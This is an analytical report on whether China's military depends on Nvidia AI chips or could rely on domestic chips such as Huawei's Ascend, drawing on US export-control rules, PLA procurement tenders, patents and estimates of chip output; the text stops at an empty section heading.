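# Does China's military need Nvidia chips, or can domestic chips suffice?

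## The chips, the buyers and what it means to need them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, largely on the grounds that they would strengthen China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for these chips, says the PLA does not need them. McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, have read thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they find that the PLA keeps asking for the chips. Both statements can be true because the two sides mean different things by "need".

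### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or, in Nvidia's case, a GPU, is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, consist mostly of that arithmetic. A good chip also has to fetch numbers quickly from its memory (memory bandwidth) and exchange data quickly with other chips (interconnect bandwidth), since large models do not fit on one chip. Its usefulness also depends on software, because researchers have written most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that code to another maker's chip takes work.

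How much computing a user needs depends on the job. Training creates a model from data and, by a common rule of thumb, takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would take about 500 years to train the model, and a developer would need about 6,000 chips to finish in a month.

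Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of specialized data. The same formula applies, but D is much smaller. With 100 million tokens of data such as annotated sensor reports, the same model needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a server with eight H100s could complete in under four hours if everything fits in memory.

Inference means running the finished model to get answers. It takes about two operations per model parameter for each token, so one chip can do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer in less than a second, but memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. The total computing power needed depends on how many people and machines use the model. Organisations can also fine-tune or run models they didn't train, because developers release many models with open weights, which anyone can download, adapt and run on whatever chips they have.

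### The Nvidia models and the rules on them

US regulators grade chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued its first broad limits on AI chips on 7 October 2022. These covered chips that scored 4,800 or more on this scale and also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second or faster. Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its A100 and H100 without reducing their arithmetic speed and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed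 the H20, which does far less arithmetic than the H100 but has faster memory. David Feith points out in a Hudson Institute analysis that this makes it useful for running models at scale. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 but said three months later that it would grant licences, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the stronger H200 in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

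| Model | What it is | TPP | Export status for China, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020 | 4,992 | Controlled since 2022 |
| A800 | A100 with a slower interconnect, for China | 4,992 | Controlled since 2023 |
| H100 | Successor to the A100 | about 15,800 | Controlled since 2022 |
| H800 | H100 with a slower interconnect, for China | about 15,800 | Controlled since 2023 |
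| H20 | Weaker chip with fast memory, for China | about 2,400 | Blocked in April 2025; licences possible since July 2025 |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | about 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026, none for military users; Nvidia has stopped shipping |

"Controlled" here means that the seller needs a licence, which the Bureau normally refuses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for the H200 on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips on sale in the United States that have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. On a literal reading, the A100 and H100 also fall within those limits. But *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist,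 records show* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the A100 and A800 as banned for every Chinese buyer.

Whichever chip is involved, the exporter must certify that no military user will receive it or get remote access to it. A less noticed condition applies when the Chinese buyer rents out computing. The exporter must then verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company from releasing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s. The condition is an attempt to control models as well as hardware, though it may be hard to enforce inside China.

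Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in third countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

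The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, according to the Commerce Department's text. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) dates that to 19 November. Press accounts differ on the timing. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), published by the Associated Press on 16 November, said the rule "took effect immediately". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) said companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. The 90-day period actually applies to data centres that were already supplying significant computing to such companies. These data centres have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

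The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. A server with eight H200s has roughly 1 percent of that. The rule therefore affects companies that train or run large models abroad but hardly affects a laboratory that rents one server, although the separate bans on supplying military users may still apply to the laboratory.

The trade has changed faster than the rules. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Beijing had also been restricting imports, and cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. In mid-November, lawmakers in Washington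 were pressing for at least four more chip-export bills, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips, or are not allowed to buy them, turn mainly to Huawei's Ascend family. The other frequently mentioned suppliers are Cambricon, which specializes in designing AI chips, and Hygon, which also makes general server processors. The market-research firm TrendForce projects that domestic chips will take 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That projection covers the whole market, of which the military is a small and unusual part.

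### Who is buying

Reports that "the Chinese military" has bought a chip often concern a buyer outside the armed forces. At least five kinds of organisation turn up in the records:

- PLA units are the bases, brigades and commands of the operating forces. Their requests are the most direct evidence of what the forces themselves want.
- PLA academies and research institutes, such as the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, also belong to the armed forces. They buy for research and teaching, so a purchase may be years away from any weapon, or may never lead to one.
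- State defence firms build the equipment. China Electronics Technology Group, a large maker of radar and military electronics, is one. These firms have civilian business as well.
- Private contractors range from AI companies such as iFlytek, known for speech recognition, to small resellers of servers. A contractor's chips may serve a military customer on Monday and a hospital on Tuesday.
- Defence-linked universities are civilian institutions that do much military research. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, is one of the group known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. It is not part of the PLA, and when its management school buys two H200s, as it did in October 2026, the purchase is weak evidence about what the PLA needs.

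US law groups these buyers differently. The term "military end user" covers the armed services and also organisations whose work supports military uses, so a contractor or a university can fall under it. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, which is usually refused. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on it since 2001. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps on hold, until 10 January 2027, a rule that would extend such restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations. For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed state firm does not automatically face its parent's restrictions.

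The Pentagon keeps a third list, of "Chinese military companies", which causes the most confusion. Tencent and Alibaba are both on it. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licence records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The Bureau had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It would be accurate to say that Washington approved 225,000 chips for "Chinese military companies", but this wouldn't show whether the PLA would use any of them. Nobody has established how many of the approved chips arrived.

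### Four senses of "need"

In the weakest sense, a military needs a chip if it asks for one. The usual evidence is a tender, a public notice in which a buyer asks suppliers for bids. An award, the notice that a supplier has won the contract, comes later but still does not prove that the chips were delivered.

Saying that a buyer uses the chips is a stronger claim. It means the buyer runs its work on them, in its own server room or someone else's. Delivery records can show this, and so can research papers that list the hardware used.

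A buyer depends on a chip if it could not do a task acceptably without it. Procurement records alone cannot establish this, because they don't show what would happen if the chip were unavailable. Judging that requires knowing the best substitute, how much slower, more expensive or less reliable it is, and how much those drawbacks matter to the buyer. Dependence also varies with the task and the deadline. A laboratory might need Nvidia chips to get a result this month but not to get the same result next year.

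Finally, a military can rely on Nvidia chips indirectly, through civilian AI. It may own none and still run a model that a civilian company trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick, who treat this as a separate mechanism, find PLA units asking for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they note that many such models were trained on American-designed chips. The harder question, here too, is whether the company could have produced a comparable model on domestic hardware.

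Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was talking about dependence when he said that China does not "need Nvidia chips, certainly, or American tech stacks" to build its military. Even hundreds of tenders would not refute him, because they are evidence that the military requested the chips, not that it depends on them. The two CSET analysts say they cannot assess the scale of use from their documents. If Huang is right, the controls would still have a point, since losing chips that are convenient but not essential would set the military back somewhat.

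A hypothetical case shows how a laboratory can request and use Nvidia chips without depending on them. A PLA radar laboratory publishes a tender for a server with eight H100s, to fine-tune a model that recognises ships in radar images. A reseller delivers the server, and the job takes four days. Without that server, the laboratory would have bought a Huawei machine and an engineer would have spent a month rewriting the code. The job would then have taken nine days, and the model would have recognised ships equally well, so the laboratory did not depend on Nvidia for this task. It would have depended on Nvidia if the rewritten code had kept failing and the project had been abandoned. The tender and delivery note would be identical in both cases, and an outsider with only those documents could reasonably infer dependence in either.

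### Two thought experiments

(A) Only the military loses Nvidia chips. PLA units and academies lose every Nvidia chip they own or rent overnight. State defence firms, contractors and defence-linked universities lose theirs for military work. Chinese civilian companies keep their Nvidia chips and go on training models, which the PLA may still download or buy and run on domestic chips. This scenario isolates the military's own dependence on Nvidia. It tests whether Ascend and its rivals can handle the fine-tuning, simulation and inference that the military does for itself, and with how much delay. The military exclusion in the January 2026 licensing rule would have this effect if it worked perfectly.

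(B) All of China loses Nvidia chips. Imports stop, the chips already in the country vanish, and no Chinese company can rent any abroad. Civilian developers have to train on domestic chips and compete for them with the military, which would presumably get priority. The PLA could keep using the models already on its servers. The loss would come with the next generation of models, and the harm to the military would depend on how much the PLA gains from having the newest model rather than one a year or two old. No American rule goes this far, since chips already inside China stay there, but the controls of 2022 and 2023 and the remote-access rule of November 2026 are steps in this direction.

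## What Chinese military buyers request: Nvidia and domestic chips in public records

The PLA advertises much of what it buys. Its procurement website posts about 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, and a small share of them concern AI chips.

The earliest count, in CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), predates the broad export controls. CSET searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state defence firms published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for AI chips, covering 97 chips it could identify. It counted FPGAs (chips that a buyer can reconfigure for a particular job) and ASICs (chips built for a single purpose) as AI chips, as well as GPUs. American companies, including Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx, designed nearly all of the 97. CSET also looked for contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips and found none.

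Ninety-seven chips would fill about twelve servers, so the sample is weak evidence of how much computing the PLA had. The lack of Chinese chips is also unsurprising, because Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training only in 2019. Still, the PLA's public orders were for American-designed chips when it could choose fairly freely.

### Requests since the controls

The largest count comes from *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. The report draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a particular accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

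Some of the A100 records may predate October 2022, when the chip came under export controls. But Nvidia began shipping the H100 in volume at about the time of the first controls, so nearly all of the 58 H100 records must come from buyers who wanted a chip that the United States had already restricted.

The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Cyberspace Force and the logistics force. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit sought servers with A100-class chips to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other units wanted chips for war games and simulations of nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, which relays a New York Times account. Some of these uses are not AI. Password cracking is repetitive arithmetic that gaming graphics cards also do well, so the hashcat tender is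 weak evidence that the unit needed A100-class chips.

The largest contract WireScreen documented came from an academy, although WireScreen stresses that the buyers are operational units rather than academic ones. The National University of Defense Technology awarded 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a computing cluster of 474 linked servers. WireScreen's announcement does not name the chips. If each server held eight accelerators, the cluster would have about 3,800. It would have far fewer if most servers held only ordinary processors, as is common in scientific computing. Any estimate of the PLA's Nvidia stock would depend heavily on this one contract.

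*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a newer CSET study, covers a similar period but gives examples rather than totals. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves. The study reports requests for Nvidia and AMD chips but leaves most semiconductor tenders for later research.

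In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick described some of these requests. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to electromagnetic and infrared sensors, using two Chinese language models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. Running that model at 16-bit precision takes about 140 gigabytes of memory, which two H100s can supply. Fine-tuning all of its parameters takes about 1,120 gigabytes, by a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The laboratory was probably planning to fine-tune the model as well as run it. Another tender, in July 2025, was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system".

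McFaul and Bresnick count "hundreds" of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They say many of the documents they collected require domestic technology, but not how many. Without that number, it is unclear whether the requests for Nvidia chips are typical of the PLA or exceptions that are becoming rarer. CSET has announced a fuller study of the PLA's requests for computing but does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

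### Rented computing and university purchases

A buyer can also use Nvidia chips without owning any. McFaul and Bresnick found a July 2024 tender in which a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's A100 or its older V100. WireScreen found a larger deal, in which the PLA's logistics force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time.

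Baptista (2026) reports in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that one supplier listed H800s at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate, 20 million yuan would pay for 2 million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running for a year. That is plenty for fine-tuning and running models, but less than half of what is needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens.

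Baptista's Reuters report draws on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Most of the buyers it names are universities, including two of the defence-linked Seven Sons, Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang. Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s, the purchase in the report's headline, and Beihang works on military aviation and space programmes.

| Buyer | What the record covers | Price in yuan | Reported use |
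| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | Two H200s, bought | 874,700 | None given |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Two seven-month rentals of eight-H200 servers | 882,700 together | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | Computing service with at least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |
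| Beihang | Four A800s, bought | 489,000 | None given |

The management school's purchase of two H200s is the least important item here. If each of the cybersecurity school's contracts covered one server, that school rented sixteen H200s for seven months at almost exactly the same price. Counting only chips sold would miss most of the computing power this university obtained.

Other university records have even less to do with the military. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips under these contracts, for about $1.7 million. The purchases included chips for a hospital's medical AI platform, the remote control of a container terminal and a smart classroom. C4ADS points out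 that several of the institutions have ties to the defence industry, but so do a great many Chinese universities. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, the longer report from the same investigation, says its figures "almost certainly understate" the true volume because they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly. That is a fair point about China's total imports, but it doesn't make these purchases evidence about the PLA.

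These sums are small compared with the civilian market. Reuters' *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) identified more than $3 billion (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars) in Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia processors. The largest military contract in WireScreen's data, for the National University of Defense Technology's cluster, is worth less than 2 percent of that.

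### Hardware in patents and papers

Patents and research papers are better evidence of use than tenders, because their authors often name the machine they ran an experiment on. In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. It found that over two years, academics at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons had filed 35 patent applications that mention Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend.

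The comparison probably understates Nvidia's lead, because it sets one Nvidia chip against the whole Ascend family. It also combines one PLA university with seven outside the PLA. A clearer military example is a patent filed in June 2025 by the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering for a system that detects targets in aerial or satellite images. According to the filing, the university trained the model on Nvidia A100s.

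So at least one PLA institution has used the chips, but these documents can't show whether it obtained them despite the export controls. Reuters could not tell when the hardware left the United States, and the university may have bought its A100s legally before October 2022. AI chips work for years, and a patent filed in 2025 may describe experiments from 2023. A100s bought before the controls would therefore keep appearing in filings for some time, even if no more arrived.

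Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't "enable anything new", and that using restricted chips for military work would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance. The Rocket Force university's patent is a counterexample to the "nonstarter" claim, at least for research. Rizzo may well be right about an operational system that has to work for ten years.

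Nobody appears to have published a count of the hardware named in research papers by PLA authors. Computer-vision papers usually name the GPU in the section on experiments, so a researcher could sample a few hundred PLA papers from each year since 2020 and plot the shares of Nvidia and Ascend. This would be useful because papers aren't written to attract suppliers, and the result wouldn't depend on which purchases the PLA chooses to advertise. The count would lag behind purchases by a year or two and leave out secret work.

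### Domestic chips in military contracts

Fewer public records show the Chinese military using domestic chips, but more have appeared since CSET searched the 2020 contracts and found none. The best-documented supplier is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company that can bid for classified projects. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the company builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and advertises its "domestically produced core components". Much of its revenue appears to come from defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, all for AI hardware. The buyers include the PLA and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state firm that builds rockets and satellites.

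Contract values matter when comparing Nvidia and domestic chips. Shenzhen University paid about 257,000 yuan for each of three H100s in September 2026, according to Baptista. At that price, the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted would cost about 4 million yuan. A single Ascend contract for tens of millions of yuan would be worth more than several tenders of that size, but it would count as only one record, which might not name the chip.

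Another contractor, Landship Information Technology, integrates AI into military vehicles, including those of the state arms maker Norinco. A February 2025 white paper from the company describes a system built on Huawei chips that identifies targets in satellite images and coordinates with radars and aircraft. The paper was promotional, and Reuters could not confirm that all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. Still, the paper suggests that at least one supplier to the arms industry considers Huawei hardware a selling point.

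Sunny Cheung, a fellow at Jamestown, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and told Reuters that the military was making more use of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips among PLA affiliates, and some use of them, but could not confirm the trend. Contractors also have an incentive to say they use only domestic hardware, because military customers want to hear it. The trend is still plausible, because Beijing has publicly pressed companies to buy Chinese and CSET found domestic-technology requirements in many tenders.

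### How far the records reach

WireScreen says in its headline that the PLA "has been acquiring" Nvidia's chips, and *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) concludes that the controls did not stop military access. The Wire China, however, reporting on the same data, notes that the records do not show whether controlled items ultimately reached the military. It gives the example of Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that won a 780,000-yuan contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. The records don't show whether it delivered them. Two years later the Commerce Department sanctioned the company, saying it had acquired American goods to support the PLA's modernization.

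An award is stronger evidence of delivery than a tender. Baptista notes that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, so it is unlikely that most awards for Nvidia chips went undelivered. But WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so there were more requests than deliveries. The 177 records may also cover fewer than 177 purchases, because one purchase can produce a failed tender, a second attempt and an award.

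The search method affects the apparent balance between Nvidia and Huawei. Only about 14 percent of WireScreen's records name a model. A count of model names leaves out tenders that specify only "domestic AI servers" or a level of performance, and WireScreen's announcement gives no figure for Ascend. A Chinese server brand doesn't show that the chips are Chinese either, since some military buyers wanted Nvidia chips inside Chinese-made servers. The patent counts, 35 applications against 15, are the closest to a fair comparison, but most of the institutions behind them are outside the PLA.

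The PLA doesn't advertise everything it buys. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among the 9,000 tenders they studied. Many were for small sums, with deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA seems to have published them partly to attract companies that had never worked for it. Public tenders therefore mostly cover experiments and prototypes, for which researchers want chips that can run existing code immediately. Secret programmes may be stricter about foreign hardware, for fear of sabotage or of losing supplies in a war. If so, Nvidia chips matter less to the PLA as a whole than public tenders suggest. Secret programmes could also have the best American chips because their work matters most. The first possibility seems more likely, but this is a guess.

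PLA units and academies asked for Nvidia chips by name years after the controls began, which settles the question if "need" means only that they wanted the chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, claimed no more than this in November 2026. Its annual report describes China as "seeking" the most advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The requests also count against the argument by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. That risk may be a good reason for the PLA to avoid the chips, but some of its units wanted them anyway.

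A few Chinese military institutions are known to use Nvidia chips, but use by the rest has not been measured. Nvidia spokesperson Rizzo dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That number may or may not be a fair estimate of what arrived, but it is well below what the PLA requested, since one laboratory wanted sixteen H100s in a single tender. Rizzo also said that advanced AI systems take at least a hundred thousand chips, which applies to training the largest models but has little bearing on a laboratory that wants to fine-tune one. Contracts and patents also show some military use of Ascend chips, but not the total.

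The records contain only hints about whether China's military depends on Nvidia chips. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". The failed tenders could provide more evidence. Someone with WireScreen's 3,800 records could check, for each buyer, whether the units that couldn't get A100s bought Ascend servers a few months later and continued the project, or dropped it.

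## Whether domestic chips can meet the military's own demand

Nvidia has responded to the tenders by saying that China's military could manage without its chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in July 2025 that there is "plenty of computing power in China already" and that American technology "can be limited at any time" (Desmarais, *China doesn’t need NVIDIA chips for military power, CEO says*). In June 2026 the company told The Wire China that China's own chips are enough for "all of its military applications", with "millions to spare".

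Nvidia would sell more chips to China if Washington dropped the controls, so its word alone is weak evidence. Bresnick (2026) is a stronger source on this point because he argues for stricter controls. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, he writes that several military uses of AI, particularly computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. He calls it "unreasonable" to think that tighter controls would imperil China's military AI "across the board". But he does not go nearly as far as Nvidia, because he thinks that combining sensor data, running language models and supporting command decisions do require advanced computing.

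The argument that domestic chips suffice has four premises:

1. The military's own demand is small beside what China makes.
2. Chinese chips are good enough for the military's tasks.
3. The military gets them ahead of civilian buyers.
4. A military avoids hardware that an adversary can cut off or tamper with.

Whether the PLA could manage without Nvidia depends on how many domestic chips it can get and how good they are. Getting chips before other buyers matters only if they are scarce. The PLA has a security reason to choose domestic chips, but that doesn't mean they would meet its needs.

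### Demand and output

By the research group Epoch AI's figures, an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has about 0.79 times the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 therefore equal about twenty 910Cs. Huawei's software usually gets less out of its chips than Nvidia's does, so a cautious buyer might order forty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s by the same measure, and at that rate it would make the equivalent of forty 910Cs in about twenty minutes.

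The largest known contract, for the cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, would cover 3,792 accelerators if each of the 474 servers held eight. That is probably too many, because at that count the contract price is only about 104,000 yuan per chip, including servers and networking. Shenzhen University paid about 257,000 yuan for each H100, and Beihang paid about 122,000 for each A800. Treating the cluster as 3,792 H100s therefore gives an upper bound.

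If each of the roughly 540 records in which WireScreen found a named accelerator was a separate order for sixteen H100s, all the public requests, including the cluster, would total about 12,400 H100s. The true number is surely lower, because most of the records that name a restricted Nvidia chip are for the slower A100 or A800, and some probably duplicate others.

Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2025 differ widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites US officials who thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The consultancy SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. SemiAnalysis included chips built from a stockpile of 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by Taiwan's TSMC. The officials may have counted only what China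 could make itself, which would explain much of the gap.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a lower figure for 2026 than Epoch AI. Feith quotes its estimate that Huawei's output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s. The table counts each B300 as 2.3 H100s.

| Estimate of Huawei's output | Equivalent in H100s | Share needed for the cluster | Share needed for all public requests |
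| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US officials, 2025 | 158,000 at most | at least 2.4% | at least 8% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 880,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 140,000 to 370,000 | 1% to 2.7% | 3% to 9% |
| Epoch AI, 2026, only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 | 3% | 10% |

The last row matters because fast memory now limits production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, would have enough capacity. But the 910C has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of it to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascends will have the Chinese-made equivalent. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Huawei can probably buy in China. Another supplier, Cambricon, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's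 *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

The table compares seven years of requests with one year of output, which biases the comparison against the first premise. Secret purchases could change the conclusion, but they would have to be very large. If the military's real demand were ten times the ceiling above, it would average about 18,000 H100s a year, or 2 percent of Huawei's output on Epoch AI's main estimate and 15 percent on the lowest figure in the table. The premise would fail if the PLA wanted to build something like a leading AI company's data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 11 percent of Huawei's output on the main estimate and more than 80 percent on the lowest. No known tender is for anything close to that size.

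### Why trailing Nvidia can still be enough

Two official American assessments seem to contradict Nvidia. In November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD, AsiaOne reports. The Commission also found China behind in memory, chipmaking tools and software, and called the resulting gap in computing "substantial", according to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*. These findings compare Chinese and American products and the two countries' total computing power, but they don't establish how much the PLA needs.

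The other assessment is the Department of War's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025. Its passage on AI chips states that China's AI sector "remained constrained" in 2024 because it could not get enough high-performance chips, and describes how the industry copes, including by stockpiling and using shell companies. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes in *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) that the Pentagon found the Chinese military "reliant on American AI chips", which is a different claim. A constraint on companies such as DeepSeek may well reach the PLA through the models they make, but that would not mean the armed forces rely on American chips for their own work.

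The chips that the PLA has been asking for are a better standard for judging domestic chips than Nvidia's newest product, because a ranking can't show whether a chip is adequate for a task.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 |
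| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 |

On paper, Huawei has already passed Nvidia's A100, the chip that Chinese military buyers name most often in WireScreen's records. Huawei's 910C does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as the A100 and has more memory. The 950PR also beats the A100 on arithmetic, though its memory is the slowest in the table.

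The gap between Chinese chips and Nvidia's best will keep growing, but that won't make Huawei's 910C worse at finding ships in radar images. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in peak speed per chip to reach about 17.5 times that year.

Software is a more serious weakness. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is years behind. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the training failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) attributes the story to industry reporting rather than stating it as fact. A PLA laboratory fine-tuning a model on two or three servers would avoid most of the trouble of coordinating thousands of chips, but it couldn't count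 on a team of Huawei engineers for help.

The work needed to switch from Nvidia to domestic chips depends on how a laboratory wrote its programs. PyTorch, the toolkit that most AI researchers use, has a version for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a standard image classifier may need only small changes. Moving a program with hand-written CUDA code requires a programmer who understands both chips. That work may not carry over to a second Chinese supplier, since the House Select Committee counts about a dozen Chinese chipmakers with incompatible software. Huawei has tried to make switching easier by giving its 950 series hardware support for the way CUDA programs divide up their work. RTHK (2026) reported that buyers at Chinese technology companies were "much happier" with the new chip's compatibility.

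### Five kinds of military work

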